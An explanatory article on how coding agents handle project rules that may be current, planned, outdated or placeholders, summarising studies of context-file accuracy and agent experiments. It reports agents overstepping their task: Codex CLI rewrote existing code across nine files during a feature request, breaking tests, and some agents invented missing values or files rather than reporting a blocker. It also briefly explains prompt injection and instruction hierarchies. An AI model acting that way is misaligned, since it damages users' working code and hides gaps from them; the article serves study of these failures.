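# How coding agents tell current project rules from planned ones

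## What does it mean for an agent to enforce an unfinished artifact?

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands to carry out a software task, such as adding refunds to a billing system. It works in the project's repository, the folder that holds the code, the documents about it and a record of every past change. Any text or code that a team keeps there is a project artifact. Some artifacts don't describe the current system, such as design drafts, policies that came with a template, notes about postponed work, and rules for a system the team hasn't built yet. Few of these are labeled to show whether the team endorses them today. Coding agents often act on them anyway, and sometimes break working code as a result.

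### What reaches the agent

A language model on its own only produces text. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, which is everything except the model: the loop that keeps it working, the tools it can call, the text it receives, and the permissions that limit it. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are both harnesses. The text matters most here, because the harness determines what text the model receives before it starts and in what role.

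A coding agent starts every session with no memory of the project. Developers make up for this with a context file, usually CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the harness loads at the start of each session. Codex reads its files before it does any work, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*. Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues (2025) sorted the headings of AGENTS.md files for *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* and found that coding conventions were the most common topic, followed closely by contribution guidelines and project structure. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) notes that the agent itself can write the first version of such a file. A line that looks like a team decision may therefore have begun as a model's guess about the code.

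Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, report that Claude Code places the context file in a message ahead of the task, with a preamble that ends "you MUST follow them exactly as written". The code, by contrast, arrives only when the agent opens a file, as tool output, which developers train models to give less authority than instructions. This training protects agents from hostile commands in web pages. Anthropic's documentation gives the context file a lower standing than the preamble does. It describes the file as "context, not enforced configuration" and directs anyone who needs a hard stop to hooks, which are commands that the harness runs whatever the model does. Here, an agent enforces a rule when it acts on the rule as binding, even if no software forces it to comply.

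Agents also come across text that the harness does not load in advance, such as tickets, specifications, and stubs, which are empty functions that hold a place for unwritten code. The most familiar example is the TODO comment, a note in the code that marks work left for later, such as `# TODO: switch to integer cents`. Programmers also write FIXME or HACK. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites earlier work by Sierra and colleagues, who found that such comments can point to places where the code departs from the intended design. Unlike a TODO comment, a line in a policy or context file usually gives no sign when the work it describes is unfinished.

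### Four states a sentence can be in

A current rule is a requirement that people and agents on the project must follow now. "Run the tests before you commit", an example from Xu and Wu, would normally be a current rule.

A planned rule is a requirement that the project intends to adopt or reach but has not yet. One TypeScript project that Ghimire and Damian examined had a rule in its context file against importing MUI, a library of interface components, with a note that the team was actively removing it. On the day the team wrote the rule, 132 imports in the code violated it. In early 2026, when the researchers took their snapshot, 74 still did.

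An outdated rule is a requirement or description that once held and no longer does. For 13 days after the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, one of its instruction files for agents still described the dashboard as React 18 and included advice to skip React 19 patterns. Xu and Wu found this case in the project's public history.

A placeholder is text or code that fills a slot but that nobody has adopted as a decision, such as template wording or the path `src/{name}/`. Ghimire and Damian's software skipped obvious placeholders when it collected paths from context files. They reviewed 180 missing paths from those files by hand and still found 20 that were placeholders or examples.

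Real sentences fit these states less neatly. The MUI rule is a plan for the old code, but the team presumably wants new code to follow it already, which is how Ghimire and Damian cautiously read migration rules. A rule's state therefore depends on the code it covers, and the same sentence can be current for new files and planned for the rest. Some plans are also never carried out. Among the wrong paths, Ghimire and Damian found folders from a planned layout that nobody built. A line describing such a folder was never true, so "outdated" does not quite fit. An agent does best to treat it like a placeholder, since nobody expects the project to follow it.

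A sentence can also go out of date while its wording stays the same. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) searched the history of each project for real examples. A script compared every path in the context files with the repository's current contents and past changes. Two coding agents then checked whether each suspect line still presented the old path as current guidance. The lines that qualified had been correct before a documented change and wrong after it.

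### Text that describes and text that prescribes

Descriptive text states what the system is, while prescriptive text states what it should be or what people should do when they work on it. The difference matters when text and code disagree, because somebody should correct the text if a description is wrong, but the code if it breaks a prescription that is in force.

Mohsenimofidi and colleagues read 50 sections on conventions in AGENTS.md files and found both descriptions, such as "This project uses the Linux Kernel Style Guideline", and instructions, such as "Follow the existing code style and conventions". They also found prohibitions, rules with reasons attached, and rules that apply only under a condition. Research on software architecture has long distinguished prescriptive from descriptive architecture, and Ghimire and Damian observe that context files mix the two in one list.

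CLAUDE.md mixes facts and orders partly because Anthropic advises users to put into it whatever they would otherwise have to re-explain. Its examples of good instructions include both "API handlers live in `src/api/handlers/`" and "Use 2-space indentation". The mixture usually does little harm, since anyone who knows where the handlers are also knows where to put the next one.

Grammar does not sort the list either. Xu and Wu point out that "Use print() for progress messages" has the form of a command but describes how the code looked when someone wrote it. Once the team moves to a logging library, that description is false, but the line still reads as a command. Conversely, a team halfway through moving its handlers might write that they "live in" the new folder and mean it as an aim.

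### One conflict, several histories

A billing project's AGENTS.md might contain the line "Store money as integer cents" while every module in the code stores amounts as floating-point numbers. The rule is meant to prevent small errors. As *Converting Binary Floating-Point Numbers to Shortest Decimal Strings* (2026) explains, most decimal fractions have no exact binary floating-point form, so in many languages 0.1 plus 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004. Storing 19.99 dollars as the integer 1999 avoids this. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on a conflict of this kind, and also on the reverse, where the written standard called for floating point.

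Now a developer asks an agent to add refunds. What the agent should write depends on why the line and the code don't match.

| What happened | State of the line | The new refund function | The existing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team adopted cents, and later code broke the rule by mistake | Current | Use cents, and convert where it meets the faulty code | Report the defect |
| The team wants to move to cents and has not started | Planned | Match the modules around it | Leave it alone |
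| The team used cents once and deliberately gave them up | Outdated | Match the modules around it | Leave it alone and report the line |
| The line came with a template | Placeholder | Match the modules around it | Leave it alone and ask whether anyone wants the rule |

If the new function writes 1999 into a field that older modules read as dollars, a customer gets back 1,999 dollars instead of 19.99. But a team that has already begun the move may want new code to use cents and convert amounts where it meets the older modules. The line is then current for the refund function and planned for everything else.

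The agent receives the same line and the same code in every row. Always following the file suits only the first row, while always following the code suits the other three but spreads a bug through the handling of money in the first. The rows don't show how often each case occurs, and in a project where most conflicts are plain bugs, following the file would be the better bet. Using integer cents would be sensible in all four rows, so the rule's merit is only weak evidence that this team has adopted it.

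A rule in prose and an old implementation can hold two versions of one fact, with nothing to show which is current. Computer memory handles this with a bit that marks a stored copy as no longer valid, but Mohammadi and colleagues note that repositories have no equivalent. People work around this by asking. Ghimire and Damian give the example of a newcomer who reads that business code must not import `encoding/json`, finds it there in 107 places, and asks a colleague. In *Mind the Intent Gap*, Tacheny, Mens and Mahmoudi (2026) use "intent gap" for whatever a team intends but has not written down. Developers used to fill that gap from memory or by asking a colleague. An agent, they argue, invents or ignores what the text does not specify and still returns a result that looks complete. It can ask the person who gave it the task, but that person often does not know. Their argument is based on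 experience at one company and they have not yet tested it, though it fits the billing example well.

The same ambiguity limits what some of the research shows. In experiments, agents usually follow the written rule when it conflicts with the code. Xu and Wu call the files in their experiment stale, but they built the projects with the mismatch already in place, and it would look the same if the files were ahead of the code. Their result therefore applies to unexplained conflicts between text and code, where the text could be either outdated or a plan. It doesn't show what agents do with a line that a team has explicitly marked as a plan.

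### Two errors and the forms they take

An agent over-enforces when it acts on a planned rule, an outdated rule or a placeholder as if it were a current rule. In the billing project, an example is storing refunds in cents because of a template line. An agent under-enforces when it treats a current rule as optional, waived or not yet in force, such as by copying floating-point arithmetic from a faulty module even though a current rule forbids it.

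Provisional wording can lead agents to under-enforce rules. Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, describes an internal notification, `rawResponseItem/completed`, that is labeled "experimental". OpenAI's Codex Cloud already depends on it, so the repository has a rule that reviewers should preserve such notifications "even while experimental". An agent that took the label as permission to rename the notification would produce a change that compiles but cuts off Codex Cloud. Telling an agent to doubt every rule that the code breaks will reduce over-enforcement but increase under-enforcement.

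Agents most often enforce a rule by writing new code that follows it. In one of Xu and Wu's runs, Claude Code reported that the existing modules used logging, then wrote `print` because the context file prescribed it. This made the new code inconsistent with the existing modules, but the inconsistency was limited to the new feature, where a reviewer could see it.

An agent can go further and rewrite old code, as Codex CLI did in some runs of the same experiment. In one run, where the developer had asked for a new feature, it replaced an enumeration named `Column` with string constants to match AGENTS.md, and the project's original tests could no longer import `Column`.

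An agent can also enforce a rule against other people's work. Many teams have agents review pull requests, which are proposed changes to the main code. Anthropic's *Code Review* treats new violations of CLAUDE.md as minor findings and posts them as comments. It doesn't block a merge by itself, but a team can raise the severity of these findings and set its own checks to block the change. Codex similarly applies rules from AGENTS.md and cites them to the author, and it reviews every pull request at OpenAI. If the rule behind a comment is outdated, the author's code was right, and the author must either dispute the comment or make the code worse. Anthropic's reviewer partly guards against this by also flagging changes that make a line in CLAUDE.md outdated, but this doesn't catch a plan or template line that never matched the code.

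The remaining form is starting tasks that nobody requested. For example, a developer asks an agent to fix a typo on the invoice page, and the agent finds `# TODO: switch to integer cents` in the same file and begins the migration. An outdated instruction can have the same effect. Xu and Wu report that for 24 days, an AGENTS.md file in the Codex repository contained an instruction to update a document that developers had already deleted. To comply, an agent would have had to recreate the document from scratch.

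## How often do project documents describe a state the code is not in?

Ghimire and Damian found that context files nearly always name folders and files correctly, but that the code contradicts at least one in six rules about which parts of a system may use which others. Usually, the code already contradicted the rule on the day someone wrote it. Theirs was the first large study to check both kinds of claim against real code.

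### Names of folders and files

Ghimire and Damian started with a public dataset of 36,710 open-source projects, which its makers had filtered in early 2026 to exclude tutorials, homework and similar projects. They kept every project with a context file that agents load by default, and dropped files that were shorter than 20 lines or only pointed to another file. That left 3,346 projects, with 3,602 context files that each name at least one path.

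A program collected every path formatted as code in a context file, such as `src/server/routes/`, and every entry in a folder diagram. It then looked for each path in the project as it stood on a fixed date in early 2026. A path counted as found if it matched from the top of the repository or formed the end of a longer path, because some context files describe only one package of a larger repository.

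The program could not find the paths named in 2,182 of 41,090 path claims, or 5.3%. It collected claims broadly, so some of these only looked like claims about the repository. The researchers drew a random sample of 180 missing paths. A language model proposed a label for each one and pointed to evidence, and Ghimire checked the evidence and decided. Only 76, or 42%, were real errors. Another 53 did not refer to the repository, and the rest were placeholders, misread text, or files that the project generates or tells version control to ignore.

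Multiplying 5.3% by 42% gives an estimate that about 2.2% of path claims are actually wrong, with a 95% interval of 1.9% to 2.6%. There are few errors among the paths that the program did find, since 99 of the 100 that Ghimire checked were correct. READMEs, the introductory documents that projects write for people, had an estimated error rate of 3.5%, which Ghimire and Damian treat as similar to the 2.2%.

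The projects' histories show that 1,737 of the 2,182 missing paths, or 80%, had not existed at any time while the line that mentions them was in the file. This group includes almost all the false alarms, such as example paths and paths on the user's own computer, which were never in the repository. Fewer than 80% of the real errors were therefore wrong from the start. A path that did exist and then vanished is nearly always a real error.

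| | Missing paths | Real errors in the sample | Estimated real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never existed while the line was there | 1,737 | 46 of 148 (31%) | about 540 |
| Existed at first, then disappeared | 445 | 30 of 32 (94%) | about 417 |

So roughly 540 of 957 real errors, or 56%, were wrong from the start, and the other 44% are outdated text.

The path claims that were wrong from the start include references to planned folder layouts that nobody built, files that had already been renamed, and files that seem to be invented. Ghimire and Damian don't give separate counts. All errors of this kind make up about 1.3% of path claims, so unbuilt plans presented as existing folders must be rarer than that. A folder openly described as future work would not have counted as an error.

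The researchers also followed 44,732 path claims that were correct when written, for a median of 1.7 months each. In that time 1,151 of them (2.6%) became outdated because the path disappeared, a median of 20 days after the line was written. Developers or their agents had repaired 61% of the outdated claims by the end of the follow-up, mostly in the same commit (a saved set of changes) that moved the code. The unrepaired claims had been wrong for a median of 59 days by then, which suggests that a path that isn't fixed along with the code usually stays wrong.

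### Rules that the code never followed

A dependency rule, such as the one against importing MUI, restricts which code may import, or load, which other code. To find more of these rules, Ghimire and Damian searched the context files for words such as "never" and "must not" near words such as "import", which gave 1,645 sentences. The language model Claude Opus 5.5 classified 357 of them as dependency rules. It translated each rule into a list of the folders it covers and the imports it forbids, and marked about half as impossible to check, for instance because they named a part of the system that matched no folder. Splitting sentences that held several rules and removing duplicates left 184 rules from 115 projects.

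An ordinary program, not the language model, checked whether the code obeyed each rule. It compared the import statements in each source file with the rule, both at the commit where someone wrote the rule and at the fixed date in early 2026. It skipped tests, examples and scripts, since teams usually mean such rules for production code.

The program reported that the code already broke 51 of the 184 rules when they were written. Ghimire reviewed all 51 and confirmed 33, or 18% of the 184 rules. Ghimire rejected the other 18, mostly because the translated rule did not match what its author had meant. In some cases, the project had listed an exception in the settings of its automatic code checker. A second reviewer from outside the study agreed with 49 of the 51 labels, but could see Ghimire's answers and may have been influenced by them.

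The 18% is probably too low. The human review found violations of 5 out of 40 rules that the program had passed. If the same proportion applied to all 129 rules that seemed to hold throughout, there would be about 16 more broken rules. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on only five cases.

In 26 of the 33 confirmed cases, the code already broke the rule when someone wrote it, because every offending import was there before the project had any context file. According to the program, only 4 of the 184 rules held at first and failed later. These rules therefore don't fit the term "documentation drift" well, which means a growing gap between a system and its documentation and implies that the two once agreed.

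Ghimire and Damian call such rulebooks "aspirational" because the rules seem to record the architecture a team wants. Some of the files support this reading, including one that describes the folder `pkg/og/` as "legacy code being phased out" next to a rule against depending on it. Code was also more likely to break a rule from the start if the rule was about outside libraries (14 of 58) than if it was about a project's own parts (19 of 126). Several of the library rules describe a move away from the library, and a team replacing a library has reason to forbid it while the code still uses it.

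Still, this is an inference from examples, and the researchers did not ask the teams what they had meant. The same history could have other explanations. A maintainer might have believed that the code already complied. Or the team might have had an unwritten rule for years and written it down only when agents arrived. In that case the rule was already current, and the old code that broke it did so by mistake and still needed fixing.

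The import counts offer a partial test, since a team that is carrying out a migration should be removing the old imports. The MUI project was clearly doing so, having cut them by nearly half. Other projects were not, at least not visibly:

| Rule, shortened | Violations when written | Violations in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| `hopsworks_common` must not import `hsfs` or `hsml` | 127 | 124 |
| `pwndbg/dbg_mod/` never imports `aglib` | 30 | 31 |
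| Never fall back to `serde_json`; use Norito | 24 | 24 |
| No dependencies on legacy `pkg/og/` | 21 | 21 |

Even the folder that was "being phased out" had as many imports at the end as at the beginning. However, the researchers could watch the typical context file for only 67 days, which is too short to tell a slow migration from an abandoned one. The study therefore shows how many rules the code contradicted from the start, but not how many of those were planned rules.

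Commits made after a rule appeared give weak evidence that the rule already applied to new code. Ghimire and Damian examined 7,480 later commits that touched code under a rule and confirmed that only 14 added a violation. But the code already followed most of the rules, and many commits probably changed no imports, so few violations would be expected anyway. Commits with visible traces of a coding agent added violations about 1.8 times as often as other commits (5 in 1,728 against 9 in 5,752), but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance. The researchers estimate that they would need about 54,000 commits to settle it.

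The study also covers only import rules, which are explicit, use words like "never" and can be checked by a program. It would not have included a rule like "Store money as integer cents". Nobody knows whether the 18% contradiction rate also holds for naming conventions, testing requirements or security policies, and it could be quite different for rules that teams check automatically or that came with a template.

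Some project documents do label their plans. The context file of the SuperClaude project has a section headed "Plugin System (v5.0 - Not Yet Available)". *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* quotes this section for an unrelated fault, pointing to another document without explaining what is in it. Such labels seem to be uncommon. Ghimire and Damian say that most of the files with migration rules don't mark them as goals, which they recommend doing. They also cite a 2026 study by Chondamrongkul and colleagues, which found that context files rarely describe how a system is expected to evolve.

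### Outdated names, now and before agents

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, measured a different kind of mismatch that involves only outdated text. They ran an existing program, DOCER, on a random sample of 356 repositories with context files. DOCER collects words from the context files that look like the names of functions, libraries, constants or files. It then searches for each name in the code as it was when the context file was first committed and as it is at the latest commit. A name counts as stale if it appears in the earlier version of the code but not in the latest one. In one case, a context file still named a function `runDAGs` that developers had apparently renamed while rewriting the user interface.

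DOCER found stale names in 82 repositories (23.0%), but only 230 of 18,048 names (1.27%) were stale. The average repository had about 51 names to check, so even a low error rate affects many repositories. The typical affected repository had just one stale name.

One researcher inspected 50 of the 230 and judged 32 to be genuine, 12 to be false alarms and 6 to be unclear. The false alarms were mostly common English words that had once happened to appear in the code. If 64% of all 230 were genuine, about 0.8% of names would be stale, and the 23.0% would shrink as well. DOCER also missed any name added to the context file after its first commit, which partly offsets the false alarms. Treude and Baltes present the 23.0% as a sign that the method works, not as a precise rate.

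For comparison, Ghimire and Damian found an outdated, unrepaired path in 6.8% of projects. They checked only paths, which are easier to identify than names in general, so one would expect a lower figure.

DOCER cannot detect plans because it ignores any name that was missing from the code at both points, as the name of an unwritten function would be. In this sample, 11,406 of the 29,454 candidate names were not in the code at the first commit. Most were probably ordinary words, but the names of any planned functions would be among them, and the study cannot distinguish the two.

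The program predates coding agents. Tan, Wagner and Treude (2022), in *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*, built it for READMEs and wikis and ran it on the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub. At the time, 28.9% of the projects they could check had at least one outdated reference, and 3.9% of all references were outdated. They also checked the full history of 800 projects and found that 82.3% had had an outdated reference at some point. References that were outdated at the time of the study had been outdated for 4.7 years on average.

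Age is a simpler explanation than better maintenance for the difference between the 3.9% found in READMEs in 2022 and the 1.27% found in context files in 2026. The AGENTS.md convention dates only from 2025, so these files have not had 4.7 years to go out of date. The studies also used different starting points, because the 2022 study compared today's code with the code at the document's last edit. Ghimire and Damian compared path claims in context files and READMEs within the same projects over the same months, and found that the two went out of date at almost exactly the same rate.

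Tan and colleagues also told 15 projects run by Google that their documents contained outdated references. Four agreed, four replied that the text was fine, and seven had not answered when the researchers wrote up the results. In one of the rejected cases, a build setting had disappeared from the code, but users with several versions of Python still needed it to install the software, so the instruction was still current. An agent that deleted every line naming something absent from the code would have removed that instruction.

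Older research, which Tan and colleagues summarize, gives much higher numbers because it measured how many people had encountered the problem and what share of their complaints it made up. In surveys from 2003 and 2005, more than two-thirds of participants thought their system's documentation was outdated. In a 2017 survey of open-source contributors, 93% had come across incomplete or outdated documentation. In a 2019 study by Aghajani and colleagues, 39% of problems with documentation content came from outdated text. A person who had found just one bad page could be among the 93%, so the surveys are compatible with an error rate of a few percent per statement.

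Architecture documents were unreliable long before coding agents read them. Ghimire and Damian cite a 2016 survey of 395 developers, by Melo and colleagues, in which these documents were mostly incomplete, informal and outdated, and teams seldom checked the code against them. They also cite a 2015 industrial study by Buckley and colleagues, who gave architects a tool that reported where the code departed from the intended design. Four months later, fewer than half of the reported violations were gone, and the architects had often changed the design to match the code. So when code breaks a written rule, the team may later change the code to follow the rule, or may drop the rule.

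Earlier researchers did notice text that had never been true. Aghajani and colleagues had a category for documented but unimplemented behavior, which *DocPrism* (2025) calls an "over-promise". Its example comes from pandas, a popular Python data analysis library. According to its comment, one function stores a "True" each time a calculation succeeds with a certain fast engine, but the function only switches on a test mode and empties a list. *DocPrism* classes the feature as not implemented, although code elsewhere in pandas could do the recording.

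Recent tools treat cases like this as errors to find and repair. *READU* (Baek, Krampf and Pradel, 2026) defines an inconsistency as a contradiction between a document and some other fact, inside or outside the repository. This works well for catching mistakes, since every report includes the statement and the fact that contradicts it. However, the definition does not consider why they disagree, so it does not distinguish a feature that a team abandoned from one it will build next month.

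### How often teams edit context files

If teams revised their context files constantly, old plans and outdated rules would have less chance to survive. Published figures on this seem to conflict. According to Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, half of AGENTS.md files had never changed after their creation. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, found that teams had edited about four in five. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, came out in between. The studies looked at different projects at different times:

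| Study | Projects | Never edited after creation |
|---|---|---|
| Mohsenimofidi and colleagues | Mature, popular projects in 2025, AGENTS.md only | 50% of 155 files |
| Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | Projects in 2025 where agents had already contributed code | 33% of CLAUDE.md files, 41% of AGENTS.md files |
| *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* | The 100 most popular applications with a context file, January 2026 | 24% of 100 files |
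| Ghimire and Damian | Projects of many sizes, early 2026 | 38% of files |
| Zarzycki | Popular projects active in the previous 90 days, October 2026 | 18% of instruction sets |

Time probably explains much of the difference. When Mohsenimofidi and colleagues collected their data, only 5% of the projects they scanned had a context file, and many of the AGENTS.md files must have been only weeks old. A year later, developers would have had far more occasions to edit those files. Zarzycki also left out projects without recent changes, and he treated AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md as one set, so an edit to either file counted. His figure is the best guide for a popular, busy project in late 2026, while the 38% from Ghimire and Damian is closer for smaller projects.

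A file can become outdated without being edited if the project changes around it. All 24 unedited files in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* belonged to projects that were still changing, and two of those projects had received more than 1,500 commits since the file was created.

Teams can also edit a file without checking the lines already in it. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues read 100 later commits to context files and found that 66 added instructions. Removals were much less common, and the typical commit deleted fewer than 15 words. Because teams mostly add new lines and leave the old ones alone, an abandoned plan can stay in a file through dozens of edits, and a recent date on the file is a poor guide to the age of any line in it.

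### Policies that nobody filled in

Nobody appears to have published a count of projects whose security policy or code of conduct still has the template's contact field unfilled. For example, a copy of Apache's *Code of Conduct* in one of the foundation's repositories still reads "[INSERT CONTACT METHOD]" in the place for reporting abuse.

Researchers have mostly studied whether these files exist and how they change. Kanaji, Reid and colleagues (2025) sorted 711 public requests and complaints about security policies in *An Empirical Study of Security-Policy Related Issues in Open Source Projects*, and 79.5% were requests to add a policy. Those requests are about missing files, and the quickest way to satisfy one is to add a template. *On Categorizing Open Source Software Security Vulnerability Reporting Mechanisms on GitHub* (2025) comes closer to counting blank templates, because it has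 a category for policies that give no way to report a vulnerability. That category would also include policies that teams wrote themselves and left incomplete. *Beyond Adoption* (2026) traces how codes of conduct changed in 1,534 repositories, and someone could use that kind of record to count the templates left blank.

A complete policy can also fail to describe what people do. *The Introduction of README and CONTRIBUTING Files in Open Source Software Development* (2025) cites earlier findings that contributors often do not follow written contribution guidelines. A program can check an import rule against the code, but checking a rule such as "open an issue before you send a change" means looking at discussions and review records. None of the error rates for context files cover such rules.

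## What do agents do when a written rule and the code disagree?

Coding agents nearly always follow the written rule. They did so in all 39 of Mohammadi and colleagues' trials, even when the rule required worse code than the project already had. In Xu and Wu's study, two agents followed the rule in 90.1% of their choices across 40 projects, and one of them usually pointed out the conflict before complying. Whether complying is a mistake depends on why the rule and the code disagree, which the agents had no way to find out.

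### A written standard against working code

Mohammadi and colleagues put ten engineering rules in a file called STYLE.md, in a repository whose existing modules either followed each rule or did the opposite. The rules included how to round money, how to read a field from incoming data, whether timestamps carry a time zone and how to name functions. The existing code contradicted four of the ten rules in some trials and all ten in others. The agent then wrote a series of handlers, functions that each respond to one kind of request. A program checked whether each handler followed STYLE.md, the existing code, both or neither.

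Agents received one task at a time, and the next task appeared only when the previous handler existed. This made the agents decide again for every handler. In earlier designs, they read everything at the start and wrote all the answers with one shell command.

The agents followed STYLE.md on every contested decision in the 39 trials, which covered three models in one harness and a fourth agent in a different harness. No agent edited the standard or the old code to remove the contradiction.

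At first, STYLE.md prescribed good practice and the code showed bad practice, so the agents might have followed STYLE.md only because they preferred good practice. The researchers then swapped the two, so that STYLE.md prescribed floating-point money and timestamps without a time zone, while the existing modules used integer cents and timestamps with time zones. The agents still followed STYLE.md, so a preference for good practice cannot explain the result.

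Mohammadi and colleagues specified four predictions in advance, but none covered this comparison. Researchers can keep adjusting a comparison they choose later until it gives a clean result, so such findings deserve more caution. Chance is unlikely to explain a result of 39 out of 39. But all the trials used versions of one artificial repository, so the 95% interval of 91% to 100% doesn't measure how agents would behave in other projects. Xu and Wu's later experiment is more reassuring on that point because it used 40 different projects.

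### What a wrong standard costs

A second comparison measured how much harm a wrong standard does. Each condition had ten trials, and the researchers scored 3,385 decisions in total by whether the agent wrote the better of the two forms.

| What the agent had | Decisions written the better way |
|---|---|
| A standard that agreed with the code | 100% |
| No standard, only code that showed the better form | 33% |
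| A standard that prescribed the worse form | 0% |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an out-of-date convention file is better than leaving it in place. That holds for a file like theirs, which was wrong on every contested point, but most real context files are right about most things. In the conflict trials, agents kept following the rules that agreed with the code even when other rules in the same file contradicted it, which suggests that each line affects agents separately. If so, a file that is right about half its conventions would lead to the better form about half the time, compared with 33% without a file. Deleting the whole file would help only if less than about a third of it were right, assuming all the decisions matter equally. Deleting only the wrong lines is better in either case.

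The 33% is surprisingly low, since every relevant example in the code showed the better form. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found much stronger imitation. The researchers gave four agents a small web API with six endpoints (the addresses at which it answers requests) and asked them to add a seventh. When all six used a form the agents would not have chosen themselves, the agents copied it in 359 of 360 runs. However, the prompts in those runs told the agents to follow the existing code's conventions, which may account for much of the difference.

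### When the needed fact is missing

A planned rule may refer to something that nobody has built yet, such as a module or a settings file. Mohammadi and colleagues did not test that case, but they tested what agents do when a fact they need is missing. They built tasks in which each group of three files depended on a number stored in a fourth file. Then they deleted all the files that held the numbers and hid the tests, so the agent could not work out the right values.

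| Model and harness | Reported being blocked | Created the missing file | Went ahead without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus in Claude Code | 8 of 8 runs | None | None |
| Claude Fable in Claude Code | 6 of 8 runs | None | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet in Claude Code | 2 of 8 runs | None | 6 |
| Claude Haiku in Claude Code | 1 of 8 runs | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5 in Codex CLI | 0 of 8 runs | None | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 in opencode | 0 of 6 runs | None | 6 |

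In 29 of the 46 runs, the agent carried on. Some agents guessed a number, some left a placeholder, and Haiku sometimes wrote the missing file and made up its contents. The differences between models are large enough to matter even with so few runs each. In a separate set of 96 runs, Haiku reported being blocked 13.5% of the time, close to its rate of one in eight in these runs.

In half of the runs in that larger set, the placeholder said that someone had withheld the value for a trial. This made no detectable difference, as Haiku reported being blocked in 8 of 48 runs in one group and 5 of 48 in the other. So telling a weaker model that a value is missing may not stop it from inventing one. These agents had no conflicting source to choose from. An agent that finds a rule about an unbuilt module might behave differently, for instance by following the existing code.

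### Noticing the conflict and complying anyway

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects, each with three to eight modules, a passing test suite and a context file. In each project, the code consistently used one convention where the context file prescribed another. To add the requested feature, an agent had to choose between the file's convention and the code's four or five times. The choices were of 16 kinds, including how to store money, how to signal errors and whether to print or log messages. For each kind, the two conventions were swapped between file and code in some projects, so that a model's own preference for logging, for example, would match the file in some projects and the code in others.

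Claude Code ran with the model Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI ran with GPT-6 Sol. Each agent worked through every project twice under two conditions, for 320 runs in total. The prompt contained only the feature request, and nobody was there to answer questions. In the 160 runs without any added guidance, the agents made 720 choices:

| | Matched the file | Matched the code | Matched neither |
|---|---|---|---|
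| Claude Code | 86.4% | 7.5% | 6.1% |
| Codex CLI | 93.9% | 0.8% | 5.3% |
| Both | 90.1% | 4.2% | 5.7% |

Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about money and about configuration. A fixed preference for integer cents can't fully explain the money result. The file prescribed cents in about half of those projects, so that preference would have matched it about half the time. Claude Code must sometimes have copied the code or done something else. Xu and Wu don't explain this, but the stakes may matter, because mixing cents with dollars breaks a program in a way that mixing `print` with logging does not. In the trials by Mohammadi and colleagues, agents followed the standard on money too, so if higher stakes do make agents cautious, the effect isn't reliable.

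The agents differed most in what they told the user. A second model read every final reply without knowing the condition and found that Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and Codex CLI in only 2 of 80. Even in those 79 runs, 86.2% of Claude Code's choices followed the file. One of its replies listed the existing modules and said their conventions "go against CLAUDE.md". The agent concluded that the code was at fault, although the code was consistent, worked and passed its tests.

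In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex CLI also rewrote existing code to match AGENTS.md. These rewrites removed a median of 198 lines from nine files, although the task was to add a feature. These 20 runs came from 12 of the 40 projects. Each project had two runs, so Codex CLI must have rewritten the code both times in eight of them, and something about those eight projects probably led to the rewrites.

The original tests failed in 17 of these 20 runs when the researchers put them back. No other run in the experiment failed its tests. The new version may still have worked on its own, because an agent can change an interface and update the tests to match. But any other program that used the old interface would have stopped working, and the user had not asked for the change.

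### The proposed cause

According to Xu and Wu, agents follow the file over the code because the file reaches the model as an instruction in a user message, while the code arrives as tool output, like a web page or the result of a command. Codex CLI also delivers AGENTS.md in a user message, but without the emphatic preamble that Claude Code adds.

Developers train agents to rank instructions above tool output, as part of what they call the instruction hierarchy. This is meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a command in a web page or file that the agent will read. Xu and Wu argue that the same training makes agents rank an old line in AGENTS.md above the code that replaced it, because the line looks like an instruction from the user and the code arrives as tool output.

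The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives each instruction one of five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user or guideline. Tool messages have no authority, so a model should ignore instructions in them unless a higher-level instruction delegates authority to them. A context file in a user message would have user authority, while a command hidden in a source file that the agent reads through a tool would have none.

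But this ranking is about which instructions a model should obey, and ordinary code isn't an instruction. A module that calls `logger.info` is evidence of how the project works, and a model can use that evidence without treating it as a command. Similarly, an agent that reads the project's version number from a file is relying on tool output, but this isn't a prompt injection.

The *Model Spec* also gives a model grounds to set a stale line aside, because an instruction does not apply if it is "suspected to be mistaken". A model can reasonably suspect a line that every module contradicts. However, the *Model Spec* also tells models not to let lower-level content influence how they interpret higher-level principles. That passage is aimed at attempts to override the rules or argue them away, but a model could overgeneralize from it and refuse to doubt the context file even when the code contradicts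 it.

Codex CLI's rewrites are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's stated aims. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes agents as filling in missing details on their own "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". Replacing code in nine files during a feature request is a large side effect. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully match the *Model Spec*, so the document is evidence of the company's aims, not of what GPT-6 Sol learned. It also doesn't apply to Claude, which behaved much the same way apart from the rewrites.

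### How well the experiments support that cause

Xu and Wu predicted from their explanation that agents would follow the file even after noticing the conflict, and that an instruction ranking the code above the file would make them follow the code instead. Both predictions were correct. The results also show that agents can follow the file without Claude Code's emphatic preamble, because Codex CLI has no such text and followed the file more often than Claude Code did.

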